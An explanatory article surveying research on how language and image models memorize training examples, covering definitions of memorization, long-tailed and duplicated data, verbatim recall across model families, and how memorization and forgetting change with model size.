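# How memorization of training examples grows with model size, and what it says about simplicity

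## What it means for a model to memorize an example

A model memorizes a training example when it retains information about that particular example beyond the general patterns it shares with others. A language model that recites a software licence word for word has memorized it in one sense. An image classifier has memorized a photograph of a dog in another sense if it labels that photograph "toaster" because an annotator mislabelled it in the training data. Memorization raises privacy and copyright problems, since training data contain personal details and protected works. It also raises a theoretical problem, because the best modern networks memorize a lot and also generalize well (do well on new examples), while statisticians have conventionally treated the two as opposed.

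Models can memorize their training examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that standard learning algorithms reach over 90% accuracy on the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even after researchers replace every label with a random one. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must have stored them.

Researchers have no agreed definition of memorization. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *Memorization in deep learning* and found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory uses of the term. Many papers apply it to any fitting of the training data. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists six meanings, ranging from zero error on the training set to a model's inability to predict an example when trained without it. Memorization grows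 with model size under some of these definitions, but can stay flat or shrink under others.

### Parameters, loss and bits

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and model size here means the number of parameters. Training means running examples through the formula, comparing the output with the right answer, and slightly adjusting the parameters to reduce the training loss, a measure of error.

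Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A classifier's loss has the same form, with labels in place of tokens.

If the logarithm is to base 2, the loss is approximately the number of bits needed to store the text when the model is used to compress it. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The probability of the whole passage is their product, 1/64, so the loss is -log2(1/64), or 6 bits (1 + 2 + 3). Arithmetic coding can compress the passage to about this length. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it into pieces as wide as the probabilities of the possible first tokens, and keeps the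 piece for the token that occurred. It then divides that piece in proportion to the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and so on. After three tokens the remaining piece is 1/64 wide, and it takes about six binary digits to specify a number inside it. The overhead is a bit or two for the whole text, however long. A receiver with the same model can reverse the procedure to recover the passage.

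So a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual training objective for language models is therefore a compression objective. Compression also gives us a way to measure memory. If further training raises all three probabilities in the example to 1/2, the passage takes 3 bits to encode instead of 6, and the model now holds 3 bits that help to reproduce it. This measure doesn't show whether those bits are specific to the passage or come from better knowledge of the language.

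### Three notions that can disagree

Verbatim memorization, the easiest kind to picture, occurs when a model is given the text that preceded a training passage and reproduces that passage exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is prompted with "My phone number is" and completes it with the number from its training data.

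Feldman introduced the memorization score, which measures how much training on an example changes a model's accuracy on it. The score is the model's accuracy on the example when the training set includes it, minus the model's accuracy when the example is left out.

Unintended memorization counts bits. It is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what knowledge of the true data source would give, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate it by comparing code lengths under the trained model with code lengths under a reference model that stands in for the source. (The phrase has an older use, which Wei and colleagues trace to 2019, for networks that expose irrelevant secrets such as social-security numbers.)

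Suppose a training collection includes 300 copies of a famous poem, one photograph of a dog labeled "toaster", and the line "4,817 + 2,695 = 7,512". A language model trained on the text completes both the poem and the sum correctly, and a classifier trained on the photographs labels the dog "toaster".

| Item | Verbatim memorization | Memorization score | Unintended memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
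| Famous poem | Yes: the opening lines bring out the rest | Near 0: leave one copy out and 299 remain | Few bits: knowledge of the source includes the poem |
| Dog labelled "toaster" | No test: a classifier outputs a label, not a passage | Near 1: without this example the model answers "dog" | Several bits: nothing in the source points to "toaster" |
| The sum | Yes: the model completes the line | Near 0: a model that can add needs no copy | Almost none: the reference model can add too |

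The bits are easy to count for the photograph. If the reference model gives "toaster" a probability of 1/1,024, the label takes 10 bits to encode. If the trained classifier gives it 1/2, the label takes 1 bit, so the classifier holds 9 bits of information about that label. The entries for the poem depend more on how memorization is measured. Leaving out all 300 copies at once raises the score to nearly 1, and using a reference model that was not trained on the poem makes most of the poem's bits count as unintended memorization.

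Real measurements also include items like the sum. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with passages from a dataset it had not trained on, and it completed some of them perfectly, mostly number sequences, repetitions of the same few tokens and common phrases. We therefore need a baseline like this to judge how much of a count of word-for-word matches is due to memorization.

### The long tail, and why rare is different from duplicated

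Most large collections of natural data contain a few very common kinds of thing and many uncommon ones. Under Zipf's law, the standard description of this pattern, the frequency of the item at rank *i* is proportional to 1/*i*, so the second most common item occurs half as often as the most common, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. Word frequencies roughly follow this law. In the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of American English, about half of the roughly 50,000 distinct words occur exactly once.

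Many training examples can be the only one of their kind in the dataset. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds with Zipf frequencies, and we draw 50,000 examples at random. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.4, so the most common kind has a frequency of 1/11.4, or 8.8%, and appears about 4,390 times. The kind at rank *i* appears 4,390/*i* times on average, which falls to one around rank 4,390 and to 0.09 for the last kind. A kind expected to appear *m* times has a probability of about *m* times e to the power −*m* of appearing exactly once. Adding these probabilities over all 50,000 kinds gives about 8,500 examples that are the only one of their kind, or 17% of the draws, which is the figure Feldman gives for the same case. About 37,300 kinds never appear, and of the 12,700 that do, two thirds appear once.

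In a long-tailed dataset, many kinds of example are each infrequent but together make up a sizeable share of the data. Feldman applies this idea within the classes of an image dataset. The class "bird" is a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species photographed from one angle against foliage. Some subpopulations will have only one example in the training set, called a singleton, so the model has no other example of that kind to learn from.

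Rarity in this sense is separate from duplication. An item is rare if its kind has few distinct examples, and duplicated if the same item appears many times. The number of copies is its duplicate count. An ordinary picture of a golden retriever that occurs once is neither rare nor duplicated. If the only photograph of a kind of bird has been reposted on 400 websites, it is both, and deleting 399 of the copies leaves the bird just as rare.

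Studies of verbatim memorization can easily blur the distinction, because such tests mostly pick up duplicated passages. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the passages that the Pythia language models reproduce word for word into three groups. They call a passage recited if the training data contain at least six copies of it (typically licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate), reconstructed if it follows an obvious template such as a counting sequence, and recollected if it is neither. Recited passages were the majority in every model. A large total of text reproduced word for word is therefore mainly evidence about duplicates, and only weak evidence about the tail.

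### Three ways of scaling

"Bigger models memorize more" leaves open what happens to the data when the model grows.

An experimenter can enlarge the model while keeping the data fixed, or increase both together. Compute-optimal training increases both, dividing a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens to reach the lowest loss. The common rule of thumb, from the 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws, is 20 tokens per parameter. When fresh text runs short, the experimenter can make repeated passes, called epochs, over the same data.

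Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style language models can store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text can store 0.18 bits per token. A model ten times larger trained on the same text can store 1.8 bits per token, but if the text also grows tenfold, the figure returns to 0.18. The larger model can then store ten times as many bits in total, but no more for the average passage than the smaller one. Models in practice can have even less capacity per token. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the first example.

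In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained models of 10 million to about 1 billion parameters for one pass at 20 tokens per parameter. They then tried to tell training examples from unseen ones by the model's loss on them. This is membership inference, which tests whether an example left any detectable trace. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They expected roughly the same score at every size, but the scores went up and down: 0.592 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at the largest size. The scores did not rise steadily with size, but it would be rash to infer a decline, because the researchers suspect that small differences between training runs account for some of the variation. Repetition had a clearer effect.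 A 44-million-parameter model that saw its whole dataset once scored 0.620, while the same architecture scored 0.744 when it saw half the data twice, for the same total number of tokens.

The Zipf example helps explain the difference between fresh and repeated data. If we draw 500,000 examples from the 50,000 kinds, ten times as many as before, only about 8,900 kinds remain unseen. The number of singletons rises from 8,500 to about 11,900, but their share of the draws falls from 17% to 2.4%. If we instead make ten passes over the original 50,000 draws, the model again processes 500,000 examples, but the 8,500 singletons are still the only examples of their kinds, and the model has trained on each of them ten times.

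The same problem arises for quantities other than memorization. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much held-out loss, the loss on text outside the training set, rises when repeated tokens replace fresh ones. The increase is almost in proportion to (*R* − 1)*N*/*U*, where *R* is the number of passes, *N* the number of parameters and *U* the number of distinct tokens. For a model with 100 million parameters trained for four passes over 2 billion tokens, this expression equals 0.15. Tripling the model's size raises it to 0.45, and tripling the text as well returns it to 0.15. Accordingly, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion when the text was fixed, but barely changed when the text grew in step with the model. Earlier papers seemed to disagree on whether larger models suffer more from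 repetition, and much of the disagreement arose because they held different quantities fixed.

### The simplicity claim

The simplicity claim is that larger models tend to learn simpler hypotheses among those that fit the data. If this is right, extra parameters make it easier for training to find a short rule behind the examples.

Memorization seems to require a more complex hypothesis. In the classical account, as Feldman summarizes it, every mislabelled point or outlier that a model fits adds to its complexity. A classifier that matches the training label on the dog photograph has a rule for recognizing dogs and an exception for that photograph. Recording the exception takes about 20 bits to pick out one photograph from a million and another 10 to name one label out of 1,024. Ten thousand such exceptions take about 300,000 bits in addition to the rule.

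A two-part code describes data by first stating a model and then stating the data given that model, so the model's length counts toward the total. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size. At two bytes per parameter, however, the model takes up 14 gigabytes, which brings the total to 1,409% of the text's original size. Two bytes per parameter is only an upper limit on the length of the model's shortest description, so this total does not settle how simple the model is.

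Not every stored exception counts against the claim. The claim compares hypotheses that fit the data, and any hypothesis that fits the toaster photograph has to include that exception. The claim would be weakened if a larger model stored individual cases that a shorter rule would have covered.

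## Word-for-word recall in larger language models

Word-for-word recall is the kind of memorization that takes the least compute to measure in a large language model. Researchers have to train hundreds or thousands of models with different examples left out to compute Feldman's memorization score, while a recall test needs only the finished model and its training text. Much of the evidence on how memorization relates to size in language models therefore comes from recall tests.

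### The definition and the test

Carlini and colleagues measure verbatim memorization using prompts of a fixed length. They call a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model reproduces it when prompted with the *k* tokens that precede it in the training data. The model uses greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step, and a single wrong token counts as failure. Results depend on the length of the prompt and on how many tokens have to match, so a recall percentage means little without both.

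The main experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. Their training data was the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, source code and other text. Testing all of it would have taken over 30 years on one graphics processor, so Carlini and colleagues took a sample. They sampled by duplicate count, because heavily duplicated passages are so rare that a purely random sample would have contained almost none. For each sequence length from 50 to 500 tokens, they drew 1,000 sequences from each of many narrow ranges, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861 copies, for a total of about 500,000 sequences. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and passed if it reproduced those 50, or about 25 words.

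The test is strict because many training passages share an opening and then diverge, and a model fails if it continues with a different passage from the expected one. For sequences that appeared 100 times in the training data, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

### Three log-linear laws

Carlini and colleagues found that word-for-word recall grows log-linearly with model size, the number of times an example appears in the training data, and prompt length. Each time one of these is multiplied by a fixed factor, recall rises by a fixed amount.

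Recall rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly, though there were only four models. The models rarely reproduced sequences that had only a few copies in the training data, and the share they reproduced rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. Recall also rose with prompt length. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, or about 10 points more for each doubling.

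The largest model is 48 times the size of the smallest. At 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, that gives a difference of about 32 points (log₁₀ 48 ≈ 1.68, and 1.68 × 19 ≈ 32). The 1.3-billion-parameter model reproduced 40% of the sample, so the line runs from about 21% at 125 million parameters to about 53% at 6 billion. If we extend the line, it reaches zero near 10 million parameters and 100% near 2 trillion. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten somewhere, and the straight line can only describe the middle of the curve.

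The slope also depends heavily on the sample. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on passages drawn uniformly from the Pile. With sequences of 1,000 tokens, the largest model reproduced 7% and the smallest 4%, so the same 48-fold increase in size added 3 percentage points instead of 32. The figure of 19 points per tenfold increase comes from a sample with many duplicates.

### The GPT-2 control

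GPT-2 was not trained on the Pile, so its score shows how much of the sample a model can complete without having memorized it. The GPT-2 models are similar in size to the GPT-Neo models, but their scores hardly rose with size, which suggests that better prediction does not explain why larger GPT-Neo models complete more of the sample. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sample, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size.

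This rules out general predictive skill as the main reason for the growth. The remaining 34 points measure storage less exactly. They may overstate it because GPT-2 learned from web pages, whereas the Pile also contains a lot of source code and other specialized text. A model trained on plenty of similar code, but not the tested passages, might well have completed more than 6%. The 34 points could also understate storage, since GPT-2's training data may include some of the same widely copied passages. A cleaner control would be a second model trained on the Pile without the tested passages, which is the comparison behind the memorization score.

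### Other model families

Larger models also memorize more in other families, but the amount varies widely. Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a family trained to fill in missing tokens, and counted a sequence as memorized if the model restored every missing token. Larger T5 models memorized more, but the one with 3 billion parameters memorized only 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies in the training data. GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 53.6% of sequences with that many copies. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, whose developers had removed duplicates from a dataset that overlaps with the Pile. OPT with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than GPT-Neo with 125 million. Differences in training data can therefore outweigh a 500-fold difference in size, although the researchers could not tell whether removing duplicates or changing the mix of sources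 was responsible.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) made a broader comparison in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, testing 20 models from six families whose training data are public: Pythia, three generations of OLMo, OpenLLaMA (an open reproduction of Llama) and StarCoder, which trained only on code. They took 300,000 passages from each source in a family's training data, gave the model 32 tokens from each passage, and required its next 32 tokens to match the passage.

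Chen and colleagues describe the growth within each family as nearly log-linear, but they plotted both size and recall on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means that each tenfold increase in size multiplies recall by a constant, whereas in the law of Carlini and colleagues the same increase adds a constant number of points. We can roughly calculate the multiplier from Chen and colleagues' counts.

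| Family | Sizes compared | Passages reproduced | Multiplier per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million to 1 billion | 2,278 to 8,368 | 5.1 |
| Pythia | 1 billion to 12 billion | 8,368 to 10,647 | 1.25 |
| OLMo 1 | 1 billion to 7 billion | 5,785 to 11,287 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion to 32 billion | 39,219 to 96,284 | 1.8 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 billion to 13 billion | 22,855 to 31,365 | 1.6 |
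| StarCoder | 1 billion to 7 billion | 426,831 to 524,708 | 1.3 |

Recall rises with model size in every family, but at different rates. Pythia's count of memorized training examples grows quickly up to 1 billion parameters and slowly after that, so it does not fit a straight line on either kind of plot.

The share of passages reproduced differs between model families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder reproduced nearly 10% of its passages, and OLMo 1 had the lowest rate. OLMo 3 reproduced a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, even though it is more capable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training corpus of 6 trillion tokens. That is plausible, but the tests also differed, because each family's passages came from its own training data. At least a fifth of the passages that OLMo 2 reproduced came from Flan, a collection of templated exercises, and the OLMo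 3 sample had no such source.

### Documents and books repeated on purpose

Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, controlled how often each text was repeated in training, which researchers in the tests above could not do. They took seven pretrained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and trained them further on long Wikipedia articles. One group of 200 articles appeared once, another four times and a third six times. They held out a fourth group of 200 as a control. They then gave each model the beginning of an article and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens.

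After six passes, the models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters reproduced less than 1% of the articles on average. At 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 reproduced 47% and Llama 3.1 reproduced 67%. The law of 19 points per tenfold increase in parameters does not carry over to this setting, since it would give a gain of about 14 points between 13 billion and 70 billion.

Singh and colleagues infer that the ability to memorize whole documents emerges only at large sizes. But they tested only the last 50 tokens of each article, and requiring all 50 to be correct can make a gradual improvement look sudden. If a model's top choice is right at 90% of positions, independently of one another, it gets all 50 right only 0.5% of the time. At 99% accuracy, it gets all 50 right 61% of the time. The medium-sized models may therefore have stored much of each article and still failed the test.

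The 405-billion-parameter model reproduced over 10% of the control articles before the experiment began. Wikipedia was in the original training data of all the Llama 3.1 models, but only the largest had retained this much. During the experiment, it memorized more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for all sizes, did not suit the largest model. They also had the resources for only one run at that size.

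In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, which gave them firmer control over what the models had seen. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on 83 billion tokens, mostly web text. The researchers planted groups of 500 passages from out-of-copyright Project Gutenberg books in this text, with between 1 and 128 copies of each passage. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage. Of the 500 passages with 128 copies, the largest model reproduced 248 exactly for 8,000 tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model did so for three passages and the smallest for none, although the smallest reproduced one passage for 7,000 tokens. With fewer than eight copies, no model reproduced even 50 tokens. This fits the Llama experiment, in which the 8-billion-parameter model recalled almost nothing after six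 passes.

These controlled experiments also qualify the other two log-linear laws. Xu and colleagues found that a short prompt from the beginning of a passage worked best for the two smaller models, and that longer prompts lowered recall. Prompts that began further into the passage worked much worse at every model size, but lengthening them improved recall.

How recall grows with repetition depends on the training objective. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two models with 3 billion parameters, identical except for their objective, on book excerpts that occurred up to 128 times. One model learned to predict text from left to right. The other trained largely on rearranged documents, in which it had to predict a middle section from the text on both sides. Recall in the left-to-right model grew with the logarithm of the number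 of repetitions and then levelled off, while in the other model it grew roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions. Both models recalled little. The study used a lenient standard, counting a 32-token stretch as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, yet only about 1% of the stretches qualified in the left-to-right model.

### Predicting a large model's recall from a small one

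A developer might hope to train a small model first, see which passages it memorizes, and remove the sensitive ones before training a large model. The Pythia models are useful for testing this idea because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues compared the passages that each smaller model reproduced with those that the 12-billion-parameter model reproduced, again prompting with 32 tokens and checking whether the next 32 matched the training text.

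The largest model reproduced 95.6% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model reproduced, but these made up only 19.7% of everything the largest model reproduced. The passages it shared with the 1.4-billion-parameter model made up 55.4%, and those it shared with the 6.9-billion-parameter model made up 79.5%. So if a small model reproduces a passage, a larger one probably will too, but a small model's failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that a larger one will also fail. Biderman and colleagues advise against using small models to predict what a larger one will memorize, since developers mainly want to know which passages it won't reproduce.

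GPT-Neo shows the same nesting. In one comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced all but 293 of the 4,812 sequences that the 125-million-parameter model reproduced, along with 10,273 others. So as models grow, they mostly add to what smaller ones recall. In one exception, a training passage about a conference in Manchester breaks off at "United Kingdo". The smallest model copied the error, while the two largest followed the general rule of spelling and completed the word, so they failed the test.

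The two overlap percentages for each Pythia model also help to interpret the table above, because they let us work out how many passages each model reproduced relative to the largest. The 1-billion-parameter model reproduced 55% as many as the largest, so recall grew by a factor of about 1.8 between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. In the counts of Chen and colleagues, it grew by a factor of only 1.27 between the same sizes. Biderman and colleagues tested the opening of each training sequence, whereas Chen and colleagues took equal numbers of passages from each source and left out sources with copyright problems. The sample Chen and colleagues chose probably explains part of the near-plateau in Pythia's recall.

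### Predictable text and duplicated text

Predictable text can distort a recall curve. In the T5 results, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were recalled more often than sequences with 159 to 196 copies, which seems to contradict the idea that repetition drives memorization. Carlini and colleagues found that most of the sequences in the less-repeated group consisted mainly of blank space.

The problem is worst for passages with few copies. Carlini and colleagues examined infrequent passages that the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced, and found that they tended to be easy to complete. Recall curves are therefore least reliable as evidence of storage for rare examples.

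Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, measured the connection between recall and predictability more generally. They grouped passages by how many single-token edits separated the model's output from the true continuation, then pooled the tokens in each group and calculated the entropy, which is the average number of bits per token needed to encode the pool given how often each token occurs in it. Entropy rose almost linearly with the number of edits. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, the fitted line runs from about 3.7 bits per token for perfect recall to 10.8 bits for complete failure. Huang and colleagues had excluded passages whose continuation largely repeated the prompt, so copying from the prompt does not explain the pattern.

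As a group, the texts that models recall best thus use a narrower range of tokens. But such text is probably easier both to store and to predict, and this correlation does not show which of the two accounts for the recall. The measure also ignores word order, so it misses some kinds of predictability, such as that of numbers in counting order.

Some evidence suggests that better prediction doesn't explain all of the extra recall in larger models. In the Pythia counts of Chen and colleagues, source code made up 91% of the passages that the 160-million-parameter model reproduced and 79% of those that the largest model reproduced. Between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, the number of reproduced code passages rose by 21%, while the number from general web pages rose by 75%. Ordinary web text is usually less regular than code, so the passages that larger models add seem to be harder to guess.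 Together with the GPT-2 control, this makes it likely that larger models store more text.

But most of that text is duplicated. Carlini and colleagues found that the models they studied rarely reproduced text that occurred only once. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models reproduced roughly 5% of the Wikipedia articles after a single additional pass, but they had probably seen these articles before. Wikipedia was certainly in the Llama 3.1 training data, and many websites copy it.

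Larger models may store much of a rare text even when they can't recall it word for word. If a model gets 49 of 50 tokens right, the test records a failure, as it would for a model that was never trained on the passage. To detect partial storage, researchers have to measure how many bits of information about the passage the model stores.

Recall of duplicated text is also weak evidence against the simplicity claim. Suppose a 50-token passage takes 150 bits to encode and occurs 400 times in the training data. Encoding every copy separately takes 60,000 bits. A model that stores the passage once can encode each copy in a few bits, which shortens the two-part code for the whole dataset. Storing a passage that occurs only once saves nothing overall, but recall tests provide the least evidence about such passages.

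## How fast larger models memorize and how slowly they forget

Recall tests on a finished model can't separate how quickly it learned a passage from how much of the passage it later forgot. A model that can't reproduce a passage may never have learned it, or may have learned it partway through training and then forgotten it. Researchers have to test the model repeatedly during training to tell which happened.

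### Passes needed to learn the training text

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and tracked two measures. *M*(*f*) is the share of tokens in the training data that a model *f* predicts correctly, by giving the actual next token the highest probability. *T*(*N*, τ) is the smallest number of passes over the training data that a model with *N* parameters needs for *M*(*f*) to reach τ. If *T*(*N*, 0.9) is 12, a model of that size needs 12 passes to predict 90% of the tokens correctly.

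This test is easier than verbatim recall because the model receives the correct preceding text at every position, and each mistake counts as only one wrong token. The training passages averaged 430 tokens, but the average unbroken run of correct tokens was much shorter, even in models that predicted most tokens correctly.

Most of the experiments used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, which is small enough to train on many times. Among models that predict text from left to right, larger ones needed fewer passes through the data to reach 90% memorization. Every model reached 40% within a few passes, with almost no difference by size, but the gap between larger and smaller models widened as the memorization threshold rose.

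Curves in the appendix show that small models at first predict more of the training text correctly, before larger models overtake them. This early lead mattered more when the models learned to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. In that setting, larger models were consistently faster only at reaching memorization thresholds of about 70% and above.

Tirumala and colleagues also used the RoBERTa corpus, which has 39 billion tokens. Many passes over so much text were impractical, so they measured accuracy on the batch the model was currently training on, and counted updates (adjustments of the parameters) instead of passes. Larger models again needed fewer updates. But the two largest models processed 2 million tokens per update and the two smallest half a million, so fewer updates did not necessarily mean less text. Much of the text was also new to the models when they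 reached it, and accuracy on new text reflects general skill at prediction. The WikiText results are therefore better evidence about memorization.

Overfitting cannot fully explain why larger models memorize faster. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while its predictions on new text get worse. Tirumala and colleagues recorded *M*(*f*) just before the loss on held-out text first rose, and larger models generally had a higher *M*(*f*) even then.

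Better prediction could explain at least this result. A model that predicts half the tokens in unseen Wikipedia articles will predict about half of those in its training articles without having stored any of them. To reach the 90% threshold, a model must have stored some tokens, since no model predicts 90% of the tokens in unfamiliar prose, but a model that predicts well has fewer left to store. So larger models may be more sample-efficient, learning both general patterns and particular facts from fewer examples, or they may have a specific tendency to store individual items. *M*(*f*) cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it counts a correct token the same whether the model guessed it or remembered it.

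### What remains after one exposure

To measure forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues interrupted training, trained the model once on a set of held-out Wikipedia text, and then returned to the usual data. Accuracy on the held-out text fell quickly, then more and more slowly, and then levelled off. They call the lowest accuracy reached the forgetting baseline, and it was higher for larger models. In the smallest model, the baseline hardly depended on whether the exposure came at the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass. Repeating the exposure raised the baseline by about a percentage point, and spacing out the repetitions had almost no effect.

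The forgetting baseline has the same weakness as *M*(*f*). A model that had never trained on the held-out text would still predict many of its tokens correctly, and a larger model would predict more. Tirumala and colleagues did not subtract these predictions, so the higher baselines of larger models may reflect better prediction as well as slower forgetting.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measures how training on a passage affects a model's ability to predict it. Feldman's memorization score also measures this effect, but the newer method does not require training more models with the passage left out. It uses difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, to compare the change in how well the model predicts passages from a batch it has just trained on with the change for passages it has not trained on, and subtracts the second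 from the first.

Suppose that just before a model trains on a batch, the passages in the batch take an average of 150 bits each to encode, and a set of held-out passages takes an average of 148. At a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the averages are 130 and 138. The trained passages now take 20 fewer bits, and the held-out ones take 10 fewer. The model's general progress accounts for a 10-bit drop in both groups, and the trained passages' further 10-bit drop is the effect of training on the batch.

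The comparison works because passages enter training in random order, which leaves no reason to expect the passages in one batch to benefit more from the model's general progress than those held out. The two groups can differ in difficulty, since the method subtracts each group's starting level. It assumes only that both groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had trained on neither, and that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

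Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models and found that memorization is stronger and more persistent in larger ones. General skill at prediction cannot explain this result, because it would improve predictions on the held-out passages too. Memorization also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, and on when a passage appeared in training. The pattern over training was similar enough across sizes that a small model's pattern could be used to predict a larger one's. This is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' earlier finding that small Pythia models are poor guides to which passages a larger one reproduces, because the causal estimate is an average over a batch and does not identify individual passages.

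Memorized passages seem to persist longer in larger models partly because later training interferes with them less. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) splits an update's effect on a passage's loss into the product of three factors. Sensitivity is how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the parameters, and magnitude is how far the update moves them. Alignment describes the update's direction on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if the update lowers the passage's loss, negative if it raises the loss, and zero if it leaves the loss unchanged.

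They calculated these factors for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using simulated updates at saved checkpoints. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the update from a passage's own occurrence had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that passage if the model reproduced it and the training data contained more than five copies. The alignment was about 0.25 for reproduced passages with five copies or fewer, and 0.18 for passages the model did not reproduce. Updates from other training data pushed against the heavily copied passages for most of training but had almost no average effect on the rarer ones. This suggests that the heavily copied passages needed repetition to stay memorized.

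This pressure to forget was weaker in larger models. The pressure from weight decay, a routine shrinking of all parameters during training, was also weaker, and in the largest models weight decay slightly helped retention. Lower interference may also explain why larger models retain rare items. The measurements are approximate because Eichin and colleagues followed only 32 passages of each kind per model and left out the part of each real update that carries over from earlier updates.

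Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less, but report that their results contradict the finding that larger models memorize faster. Tirumala and colleagues scored all the training text, while Eichin and colleagues sampled passages separately for each model size, from those the finished model could reproduce. Larger models reproduce more passages, including ones that smaller models fail on, so the larger models' samples probably contained harder text. Eichin and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence against faster memorization.

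### Random sequences and meta-memorization

With natural text, it is never entirely clear whether a model stored a passage or worked part of it out. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) removed this doubt in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by training models on 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits, which had no pattern to learn. Some sequences appeared much more often than others, following a Zipf distribution. The researchers counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. The model can't be expected to get every bit right in most sequences, because it has to guess the opening bits until it can recognize which sequence it is in.

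Larger models still memorized a sequence of a given rank earlier in training than smaller models did. Knowledge of language cannot explain this, because these models had none.

Rarer sequences also needed fewer presentations to be memorized than common ones. A model usually memorizes a rare sequence later in training because it takes longer to come up, so Nguyen and colleagues inferred that models get better at memorizing as they train, which they call meta-memorization. To test this, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 updates. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start.

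The improvement follows a power law. Suppose the number of bits that a model stores per presentation at time *t* grows as *t* to the power β. If the model had seen one sequence at every step, the total it could have stored by time *t* would grow as *t* to the power β + 1. The sequence at rank *k* receives a share of this total proportional to 1/*k*, and the model has memorized it when the share reaches 100 bits. This takes a time proportional to *k* to the power 1/(β + 1). Multiplying this time by the sequence's frequency gives the number of presentations needed, which is proportional to *k* to the power −β/(β + 1).

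If models did not improve, β would be 0 and every sequence would need the same number of presentations. In the 12-layer models, the number fell as *k* to the power −0.7, so a sequence ten times rarer needed only a fifth as many. Setting β/(β + 1) equal to 0.7 gives a β of about 2.3, so the rate of memorization grows fivefold each time training time doubles. The one-layer models had an exponent of −0.85, which gives a β of about 5.7. These estimates are rough, because a small change in the measured exponent changes β a lot when the exponent is close to −1.

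The exponent was nearly the same at every size. Larger models differed mainly in how long they improved before levelling off. After the switch to new sequences, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of them after a single presentation.

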